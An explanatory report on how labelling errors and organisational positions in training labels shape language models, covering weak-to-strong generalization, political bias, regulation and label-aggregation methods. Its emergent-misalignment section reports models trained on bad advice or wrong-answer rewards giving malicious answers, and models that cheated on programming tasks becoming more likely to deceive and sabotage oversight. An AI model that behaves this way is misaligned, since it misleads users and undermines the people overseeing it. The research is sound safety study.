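### Models that outdo their labellers

If a model learned only what its labeller accepts, it could never become more accurate than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that it can. Working at OpenAI, they used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human labeller:

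1. They trained a model of roughly GPT-2's ability on correct answers and had it label new questions.
2. They trained a much stronger model, in most cases GPT-4, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the stronger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They reported the share of the gap that the stronger model recovered:

- share recovered = (score after training on weak labels − weak labeller's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak labeller's score)

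If a labeller gets 60% of answers right, and a stronger model gets 75% after training on the labeller's answers but would get 90% after training on correct ones, the model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. Across 22 language tasks, the strongest models typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing to more than 40%. In predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward model, it was usually around 10%. That task is the closest of the three to RLHF, so the better results on the other two may not carry over.

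The gains probably arose because the stronger model had already learned most of the relevant knowledge in pre-training, so the labels only had to indicate the task. The stronger model also copied some of the labeller's mistakes, since it agreed with the labeller more often than the labeller was right. On some tasks its accuracy rose at first and then fell as it fitted the labeller's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

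### Which errors a model copies

Burns and colleagues controlled the type of labelling error in further experiments. In one, the labeller used only some of the internal features available to the stronger model, so the stronger model could in principle reproduce every mistake. The stronger model became barely more accurate than the labeller. When they replaced these errors with an equal number of random ones, the model became much more accurate than its labels. When they combined the two types, the model largely ignored the random errors and reproduced the predictable ones.

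Models easily copy very simple error patterns. When the researchers reversed the labels on the longest questions, the model picked up these errors much faster than a weak labeller's natural mistakes. In the most extreme case, they added the labeller's verdict to the question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Training on labels then amounted to training the model to be sycophantic, and it recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

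So a model tends to copy the errors that it can predict from the question. This makes the distinction between random and systematic error more precise. The model cannot predict a tired paediatrician's slip from the question, but it can predict a mistake that comes from a shared textbook, especially if it has trained on the same textbook. It can also predict labellers' tendency to trust confident wording, because it can recognise the wording.

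Encouragingly, larger models copied the weak labeller's errors less than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than their models were at imitating GPT-2, since pre-training text is full of human judgements. That text also contains many correct human answers, so it is easier to outdo a weak labeller on today's questions than on ones nobody has ever answered correctly. Burns and colleagues also trained their models to predict labels, without the reinforcement learning stage.

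Adding a term to the loss that strengthens the model's confidence in its own predictions, even against the label, reduced the copying. With the weakest labeller and the strongest model, this raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like Online Label Refinement, though, it could lead the model to overrule a specialist's correct label on a popular myth.

Another option is to train only on questions that are easy enough to label correctly, and hope that the model also becomes truthful on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues discuss this as the first thing a developer would try. When Burns and colleagues tried it with chess, models trained on correct answers to easy puzzles improved on puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse. Results on language tasks were more promising for large models.

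*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how accurate the stronger model can become. These limits depend on the labeller's accuracy and on how well the labeller's confidence matches that accuracy. The paper also recommends against training for too long, because the model then fits the labeller's errors. Better labels are therefore still worth paying for, even when the model knows more than the people who make them.

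### Wrong answers and misconduct elsewhere

When a model copies a labeller's error, the error normally concerns the subject of the label, but training can also affect the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

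Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding wrong answers can have the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher rewards for inaccurate answers. They trained each model in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, then gave it 44 unrelated prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it expressed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

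Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had no safety training. Since the reward is only a number, the models can't have copied the misalignment from example answers. Some models referred in their written reasoning to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on wrong advice written by a model. One version, trained on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. To find the cause, they looked inside the model and found a feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They propose that a model learns to portray many characters in pre-training, and that training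 on bad advice brings out characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

They also measured how much of the data had to be bad to cause misalignment, by fine-tuning on 6,000 example answers instead of using rewards. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. These aren't safe limits, because the internal feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the models still passed the behavioural test. These percentages also can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers.

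In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, reported that some wrong examples do much more harm than others. Working at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, they fine-tuned smaller open models on OpenAI's collections of bad advice about cars, careers and education. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then estimated each example's influence on this behaviour and trained the model again on selected parts of the data:

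| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad career advice | about 45% |
| A random 20% removed | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

Training on just 5% of a collection, or roughly 300 examples, also produced misaligned answers, at rates from 20% to 60% depending on which examples were chosen. Every example in these experiments was bad advice, so this doesn't mean that a dataset with 5% errors is dangerous. Automated ratings of how harmful each example was only partly predicted its influence, and the most influential examples differed from model to model. A developer who wanted to remove the worst ones would have to identify them for its own model.

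### Honest mistakes

The wrong answers in these studies were deliberate. Wang and colleagues asked a model to write them, or told a grader to reward inaccuracy. An expert who mistakenly believes that aspirin is safe for a child with flu produces an equally dangerous label, but that label is mixed in with many correct ones.

That difference probably matters a great deal under reinforcement learning. With 50 wrong answer keys in 1,000, a model that played a character who always gives bad advice could earn at most 50 points, far less than it would earn by telling the truth or predicting the experts' answers, so training would push it away from the malicious character and towards a sincere but sometimes mistaken expert. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' grader made bad advice the highest-scoring strategy across a whole field.

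Their results with ordinary human-written data also suggest that honest mistakes are less dangerous. Fine-tuning on this data caused broad misalignment only when it also made the model slightly incoherent, or when the model was already slightly misaligned. But they hadn't selected the data for its factual errors, so this is an indirect test.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and a subtle falsehood can look just like an honest mistake. Wang and colleagues list poor-quality training data among the ways the problem could arise in practice. The risk is presumably highest when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of answers from its own specialists in one field, because a misconception they share could make much of the data wrong. Error rates in the chemistry and biology answers of Humanity's Last Exam are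 close to the 25% at which wrong health advice caused misalignment. However, a wrong answer about a noble gas suggests a malicious adviser much less strongly than a wrong dose does, and Paulo and colleagues' results show that the share of wrong examples is a poor guide to the risk on its own.

None of these experiments trained a model on experts' honest mistakes and then measured its behaviour in other fields. In what is probably the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. Like a model that exploits labellers' mistakes, these models earned rewards for work that only appeared to be correct. They showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts, but they became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. If honest labelling mistakes do affect a model's wider behaviour, it may be because the model learns to earn rewards by fooling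 the person who checks its work.

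## What happens when an organisation's own position is written into the labels?

A rule in the labelling guidelines affects every label it covers, whereas an expert's honest mistake usually spoils only a few. Suppose an aspirin manufacturer trained a chatbot and told its labellers to treat aspirin's link to Reye's syndrome as unproven. The labellers would agree almost perfectly, and the model could predict the wrong labels from the question alone, so it would readily learn to copy them.

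### xAI's instructions to its tutors

The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its labellers tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on the documents xAI gave new tutors. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, these told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The chatbot, Grok, wasn't supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it also wasn't supposed to claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, reviewers were told to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Lee's *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be Non-Woke or Truthful, Not Both* quotes a worker who thought the general idea was to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

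xAI describes its aim as finding the truth, "whether politically correct or not", in Musk's words. Parts of the documents fit that aim. An answer that gives equal weight to a true claim and a false one is a bad answer, and telling tutors to mark it down should make the labels more accurate. A company can also have a good reason to name one kind of error. If most labellers share a political outlook, their mistakes will tend to lean the same way.

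Whether naming one side helps depends on the errors the model starts with. Suppose it gives 100 false answers on political subjects, 80 favouring the left and 20 the right. Tutors told to look for errors favouring the left catch 80% of those and 40% of the others. They miss 16 errors that favour the left and 12 that favour the right, so the remaining errors are fairly balanced. If the 100 errors had been evenly split, the tutors would have missed 10 and 30, and the remaining errors would favour the right by three to one. The total falls by more than half in both cases, so the company could truthfully report that its tutors had made the model more accurate. These numbers are invented, and the real ones aren't public.

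The instruction about both sides also requires someone to decide when one side has no merit. A tutor who decides from the evidence gives xAI independent information, while one who looks for "woke ideology" extends the company's views, in Coyne's terms. In the documents, xAI seems to ask for both. Khaleda Khan, the journalist who spent six months at xAI, traced sources and corrected made-up facts, so at least some of the work was ordinary checking. How xAI turned its tutors' judgements into rewards isn't public either, so nobody outside the company can tell how much these instructions changed Grok.

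### What the New York Times measured

Grok's answers moved to the right in 2025, but the best-known measurement of this shift examined system prompts, the written instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and doesn't isolate the effect of labels. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

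One question to Grok was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, which told it to be politically incorrect, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on the government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

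The reporters were testing how a few sentences of instruction affect a model that has already been trained. They also tried a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is weak evidence that the tutors' labels hadn't given Grok a strong conservative slant, since the labels may have pulled a left-leaning model towards the centre. Testing that would take a version of Grok trained without the tutors.

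Grok also picked up Musk's opinions through search. In July 2025, xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked what it "thought" about a topic, would infer that it should agree with xAI or Musk and search for Musk's posts (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). The company responded by changing the system prompt.

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, and if it publishes the prompts, outsiders can replay them. Labels take longer to affect a model, and outsiders can't remove their influence from a finished model to see what changes.

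### Does training on truth make a model lean left?

Lee recalls that when Grok 3 came out in February 2025, users of X complained that it seemed to get more "woke" as it got smarter. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had already found a similar pattern in reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones. Their experiment had four steps:

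1. They gathered four collections of true and false answers or statements. These were TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions; FEVER, which has claims based on Wikipedia; SciQ, which has science questions; and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written.
2. They searched the collections for political content and removed what they found. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change.
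3. They trained reward models of three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to score the true item in each pair above the false one. They repeated this five times for each size and collection, with different parts of the data held back.
4. They had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to be as similar as possible in style and length.

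Left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four collections. The gap usually grew with model size. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also gave left-leaning statements higher scores. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in their training data.

The lean varied by topic and sometimes reversed. These are the average gaps for the models trained on truth, calculated from the researchers' regression:

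| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines whether such gaps matter in practice. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, if a pro-union answer and an anti-union answer start out equally likely, a gap of 0.23 makes the pro-union answer about 1.3 times as likely as the other when β is 1, but about ten times as likely when β is 0.1. A developer would see this effect only if it used such a reward model on questions about unions.

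Fulay and colleagues checked two explanations. The first was political content left in the training data, but there was very little to begin with and they had removed what they found. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a reward model might penalise the word. They tested this by training a simple model on short runs of words only. It showed the same pattern as the reward models on the AI-written facts but not on the other three collections, so style explains at most a small part of the result.

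The left-leaning statements may also have been true more often. That could be the case on climate change, but many political statements express values, and a statement that the death penalty is morally right can't be checked like a claim about boiling points. The study compared statements by their politics, not their accuracy, so its results can't separate this explanation from bias. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's statements more convincingly, and the researchers acknowledge that generated text carries such risks.

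The most plausible explanation for the left lean is probably pre-training. Text that reports scientific findings may often appear on the same websites as left-leaning opinions, so a reward model that learns to favour the first could also favour the second. Larger models pick up more associations of this kind, which would explain why they leaned further. But nobody tested this in the study, and political opinions are very different from the material these models learned to judge. The classifier that Damani and colleagues fitted to mathematics answers did little better than chance on other subjects.

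The finding gives xAI's worry some support, because a developer could label apolitical facts correctly and still get a reward model with a political lean. However, it comes from small models, and the researchers tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. It also doesn't justify changing the labels, because marking true statements false to pull a model towards the centre would add errors to correct a bias that the labels may not have caused.

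### American rules on "truth-seeking" AI

The US government has made truthfulness a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. An order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 requires the models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be neutral, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's wording, which gives only one example of an ideological dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Like xAI's instructions, the order calls for neutrality but names the errors of only one side.

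In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles without the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask what the developer did in training that affects how factual the answers are. Labelling guidelines would fit that description, but the memo doesn't mention labels or the people who make them. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

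Agencies have since turned this into contract terms, which vary considerably. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause that lets the government notify a supplier of "repeated or systemic inaccurate or misleading outputs". The supplier must then correct them at its own expense, which may involve further training. If it fails to comply, the department can withhold payment. The clause contains no procedure for establishing that an output is inaccurate, or for the supplier to argue that the model was right.

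The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its AI contract clause after industry criticism. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency dropped a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. But the government can run automated tests for truthfulness and for "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend use of a model at any time. On 20 October, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original order. Compliance is mandatory, according to Harper, though officials can adapt the wording.

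An automated test of truthfulness needs an answer key or an AI grader, so somebody in the government, or a contractor, will have to decide which answers count as true. If an agency's key followed its department's position on a disputed medicine, a developer that wanted to keep the contract would have a reason to train its model to give that answer, and the developer's other customers could then get the same answer. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an agency has done this.

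The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is more helpful because it gives suppliers a reason to stop relying only on right-or-wrong marks, which reward guessing.

### Chinese rules on labelling

China regulates data labelling for generative AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence data annotation* (2025) came into force on 1 November 2025 and has sections on labelling tools, labelling rules, and how labellers are trained and assigned tasks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, but hadn't found a public copy of the final text at the time. CSET's introduction explains that "safety" in the draft covers physical harm and disinformation,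 but also the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

A companion standard covers training data and finished models. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion, and supports their registration with the authorities. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces an earlier version from 2024, which divided labels into two kinds. Functional labels taught a model to do its tasks and were supposed to be truthful and accurate, while safety labels concerned a list of 31 risks. A reviewer had to approve every safety label, but functional labels needed only spot checks, so the rules required more checking of whether an answer was permitted than of whether it was true.

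The 2024 version also limited how far a model could avoid sensitive subjects by refusing to answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer, which had to include questions about China's political system and history. A model therefore had to give acceptable answers on some of the most sensitive subjects. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a translation of the 2023 draft, also includes guidelines for answering such questions.

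"Unsafe" and "false" are different labels. A historian could label an account of the 1989 killings in Beijing true, and a safety reviewer could label the same account unsafe. Storing the labels separately preserves the historian's judgement, but if the developer combines them into one reward, the model learns only to avoid the account, and may learn to give a false one if that scores better.

It's hard to know how closely developers follow these rules. The letters GB/T in the standards' numbers mean that they are recommended, not compulsory, although a company that needs to register its service has a reason to comply. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the final companion standard, expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. A model's refusal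 to discuss a topic also doesn't prove much about its labels, because a guardrail can filter out certain requests or answers without changing the model. Snoswell gives DeepSeek's censorship of Tiananmen Square as an example of a guardrail.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

An organisation can also write somebody else's position into its labels, usually because it trusts the source. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter, under the heading "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets released when an infected person coughs, sneezes or speaks. That July, after 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, the WHO accepted that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021, it advised the public that the virus can spread through particles that hang in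 the air indoors, and in December it began to use the word "airborne".

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot developer adds the question "Is COVID-19 airborne?" to its training set in April 2020. Its list of permitted websites includes the WHO's, so all five physicians follow the first statement and mark "no" as the true answer, which goes into the answer key. The developer also uses the question as a hidden test item, and an engineer who studies how particles move through air loses a point for answering "yes".

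Suppose the model then answers the question eight times, with six answers of "no", one "yes" and one that scientists don't yet agree. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Reward | "No" | "Scientists don't yet agree" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Three-way, with the cautious answer counted as an abstention | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |

The cautious answer was the best one available in April 2020, and training with either reward makes the model less likely to give it. The model would learn to sound as certain as the WHO did in its post. It might also learn to give related advice, such as that opening a window does little good or that keeping a metre apart is enough. When the WHO changed its position, the developer would have to correct this key and any others that depended on the same belief, including some about windows and masks that don't mention the WHO.

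The malaria-vaccine label was right when it was made, but the COVID-19 label was too confident from the start. Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne", which specialists tended to reserve for diseases such as measles that can infect people across a large room or after the patient has left. A physician who marked the claim false in that sense had a defensible reason, but a member of the public would probably have taken the model's answer to mean that nobody could catch COVID-19 from the air in a room.

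If the labelled claim had been "The WHO says that COVID-19 is not airborne", the label "true" would have been correct in April 2020. But it would have taught the model only what a source says, as with GopherCite.

### Should a separate body set the standard?

Developers could leave these decisions to an outside body. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for this in *Truthful AI* (2021). They expect AI systems to produce a growing share of what people read, and one system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions. Laws against lying often depend on whether the speaker intended to deceive, a test that is hard to apply to a model, so Evans and colleagues propose judging the statement itself. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

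Two kinds of institution could apply a truthfulness standard. A certifier would examine a whole system before release, and an adjudicator would rule on individual statements after somebody challenged them. Either could be a government agency, an industry body or something decentralised like Wikipedia, and the standard could be optional or compulsory. Reliable certification would give users good reason to believe what a system told them, which is hard to achieve while each company vouches for its own model.

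Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture such a body. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, who would make biased rulings. Later judges could treat those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems the body had already approved as truthful, so the bias could outlast the people who introduced it. In the worst cases, a captured certifier could require "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor individual claims. Bias can also persist inside a company if an AI grader trained on biased labels marks the next model's answers.

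As protections, they suggest that the body base its rulings on outside evidence, not precedent, and that models remain free to express almost any view with a suitable caveat, such as that the adjudicator would probably consider it false. They consider it a warning sign if models are forbidden to express an opinion even with caveats. They also consider having several bodies, so that no single group controls what counts as true, but point out that this makes it more likely that at least one will be captured.

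The airborne case is a hard test for their proposal, and they mention it as an example of a statement that is much harder to verify than a car's fuel consumption. In mid-2020, an adjudicator that deferred to the WHO might have ruled that "COVID-19 is airborne" was a negligent falsehood. One that assessed the evidence independently would have needed to understand the physics of aerosols better than the WHO's advisers did. Heavy penalties would have given developers a reason to make their models avoid the subject when people most needed to know about ventilation. The caveat rule would have helped, because a model could have presented the scientists' case while stating that the WHO disagreed.

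One reply to the worry about capture is that someone has to decide what counts as true anyway. A developer that trains on true/false labels has already chosen which sources and experts to believe, or a contractor may have chosen for it, as apparently happened with Surge's list of websites. Evans and colleagues argue that some rules on AI falsehoods will probably emerge whether or not anyone plans them, so it's better to think about them early. On this view, the realistic alternative to a public standard is a private one, which is at least as easy to capture and much harder to notice.

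Openly stated rules give people something specific to object to. The GSA received more than 75 comments on its draft clause in the summer of 2026 and changed it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Miller reported that when Fox News asked about political bias, OpenAI pointed to the document's instruction to "assume an objective point of view". The company added that fewer than 0.01% of responses show any detectable bias.

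This reply is partly persuasive, but an organisation can publish a principle and still keep the important decisions private. A labeller told to "assume an objective point of view" still has to decide how to mark a claim that the WHO denies and 239 scientists support, and OpenAI's figure depends on the company's own definition of bias. Openness also helps only where people are free to object. China published its labelling rules in draft and invited comments, but a Chinese labeller can hardly dispute the rule about criticism of the Party.

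It would be useful for developers to publish the rule their labellers follow on disputed claims. If a developer had announced in April 2020 that its labellers followed the WHO on how COVID-19 spreads, the scientists who challenged the health authorities that July could have challenged the developer too.

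## How can labelling errors be found and limited?

Outsiders can object to a published rule, but they rarely see the labels on individual answers, so a developer has to find most labelling mistakes itself. The usual method is to ask more people about each answer, which works better when they make different mistakes.

### Several experts and a majority vote

Suppose three paediatricians judge each answer, and each is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or about 94%, so using the majority label reduces the error rate from 15% to about 6%.

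A developer can get exactly the same labels with about 2.26 marks per answer, instead of three, by asking the third paediatrician only when the first two disagree. The first two agree about 75% of the time, and in those cases the third can't change the result.

A majority vote can correct one expert's slip, such as a misread dose, but not a mistake that every expert makes. If three paediatricians are all wrong about the same 15% of answers, their majority label is right 85% of the time, the same as one of them alone. On real panels, errors are probably only partly shared, because experts learn from the same textbooks but also make individual slips. Replacing one of the three paediatricians with a pharmacist who learned from different books might help more than adding ten paediatricians.

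### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives every labeller equal weight, however accurate they are. If a developer knew that a labeller was right with probability a, it could weight that person's marks by log(a / (1 − a)), the log-odds. A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. One 90% labeller therefore outweighs five 60% labellers, whose weights add up to 2.03.

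When true and false claims are equally common, a claim that the expert marks false and the other five mark true has only a 54% probability of being false. Another review would be wiser than simply storing "false".

Developers seldom know how reliable their labellers are. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates it from the pattern of agreement, without any known answers:

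1. Take the majority vote on each answer as the provisional truth.
2. For each labeller, estimate how often they mark true answers "true" and how often they mark false answers "true".
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 compares two products. The first is the overall share of true answers multiplied by each labeller's probability of giving the mark they gave if the answer were true. The second is the same calculation for false answers.

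The Dawid–Skene method keeps two rates per person because people can err in one direction. If a labeller marks nearly everything true, their "false" labels are much more informative than their "true" labels. In simulations with three labels per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the right labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. The gap widened when the labellers' errors depended on the right answer, with Dawid–Skene recovering 88.1% and majority voting 79.4%. The method needs no extra labels, only a record of who made each one.

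But the method assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently, given the true label. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) includes this assumption in its version of the formula. When the assumption is false, the method can penalise the only labeller who is right.

Suppose four generalists and a cardiologist judge 100 claims about heart drugs. The generalists rely on the same website and get the same 20 claims wrong, while the cardiologist gets all 100 right. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority answers, so it counts the cardiologist as wrong 20 times and estimates their accuracy at 80%, for a weight of 1.39. The generalists always match the majority, so each gets a weight of 4.60 even if the developer caps estimated accuracy at 99%. On the 20 disputed claims, the generalists' combined weight is 18.4 against the cardiologist's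 1.39, and the method reports the wrong answer as virtually certain, whereas a plain count of four to one would have left some doubt.

Known answers can help. The GitHub study started the procedure from 400 human-made gold-standard labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test for models that process sound and video, fixed the answers to a trusted set of items and also gave its in-house experts a starting credit equivalent to 50 correct marks. The same credit would raise the cardiologist's estimated accuracy only to about 87%, which isn't nearly enough. Including some claims like the disputed 20 among the known answers would work better, if the truth came from clinical trials and not from another panel. The generalists' shared mistake would then lower their estimated accuracy.

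### Learning whom to trust during training

Dawid–Skene settles the labels before training starts and needs several marks per answer. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate reliability while the model trains, which also works with one mark per answer. Each labeller has an expertise score, β, between 0 and 1. The method treats a labeller's mark as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

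- probability of a mark = β × (model's probability for that mark) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible marks, so it is 2 for true/false labels. Training adjusts each person's score and the model together. If someone's marks fit what the model is learning from everyone else's marks, their score rises and their marks count for more.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three sets of real crowd labels, for personal attacks, toxic comments and film review sentiment. It beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. For personal attacks, with one label per comment, it raised a small model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority voting.

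These gains are probably larger than a developer with a carefully chosen workforce would see, because the researchers built each labeller pool from the people who agreed most and least with the right answers. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

They also simulated one labeller who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time. When all three labelled every question, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels answered 19.4% of science questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for majority voting and 56.6% for REALM. The two bad labellers had led Dawid–Skene towards the wrong consensus.

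REALM's success here is a little suspicious, because the labels alone favoured the bad labellers. On questions with only two options, two people who are wrong 90% of the time and one reliable person produce the same pattern of labels as two reliable people and one unreliable one. REALM probably told these cases apart using what the model had learned in pre-training. If so, REALM, like Online Label Refinement, could overrule a specialist who correctly labels a popular myth as false.

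The formula shares a weakness with KTO when it is used with single labels, since it removes most of the influence of an expert who corrects a confident mistake. Suppose the model gives "false" a probability of 2% and an expert marks the answer false. Compared with ordinary training, the label has about 26% of the effect under REALM if the expert's score is 0.9, and 4% if the score is 0.5.

Labels with only two options also make the scores less accurate. On one set of two-option questions, REALM gave the 90% labeller a score of only 0.28, although it still ranked that person first. The models had at most 780 million parameters and were trained by fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The basic version gives each person a single score across all subjects, which is a poor fit for a cardiologist who also labels questions about skin. A version with a separate score for each subject also beat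 ordinary training in every comparison.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, went further and allowed negative trust. Their method learns a reward model from comparisons, as in classic RLHF, but multiplies the difference between two rewards by a trust score α for each expert:

- probability that the expert prefers A to B = σ(α × [r(A) − r(B)])

If α is positive, training follows the expert's choices. If it is near 0, they have little effect, and if it is negative, training reverses them. Reliably wrong choices provide as much information as reliably right ones, so this approach would suit the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answer.

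The researchers tested it on simulated robots with simulated experts. In one task, a two-legged figure learned to walk from the judgements of five experts, and the score could reach 1,000:

| Experts | 500 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Five reliable | 891 | 943 |
| Three reliable, two who always reverse | 65 | 954 |
| Two reliable, three who always reverse | 36 | 14 |

The method recovered completely with enough data and a reliable majority, but more data didn't help without a reliable majority. This is because changing the sign of every reward and every trust score in the formula leaves all the probabilities the same, since the two minus signs cancel. The comparisons therefore fit equally well whether the majority is honest and the minority is lying or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even when the trust scores are limited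 to a fixed range.

This method could seriously misjudge honest experts. If a developer sent its panel only the claims on which the cardiologist and the generalists differ, the cardiologist would disagree with the majority every time. The method would then give the cardiologist negative trust and treat each correct label as evidence that the opposite label is right.

### Keeping the disagreement

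All of these methods produce a single verdict. A developer can instead keep the spread of votes it has already paid for, at no extra cost. But training on every individual vote isn't enough to teach a reward model where labellers disagree. When Zhang and colleagues did this with preference comparisons, the model still couldn't tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. The chance that it ranked a disputed pair as more doubtful than an agreed one was 0.44, slightly worse than a coin flip.

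An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, so a middling number could mean that all the labellers found the answer mediocre, or that half rated it high and half rated it low. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both an average and a spread for each answer. It detected disputed pairs with a score of 0.615 and predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary model. On another dataset, predicting how many labellers would give each of five ratings raised the score to 0.648. Both scores are better than chance, but a developer using these methods would still miss many disputes.

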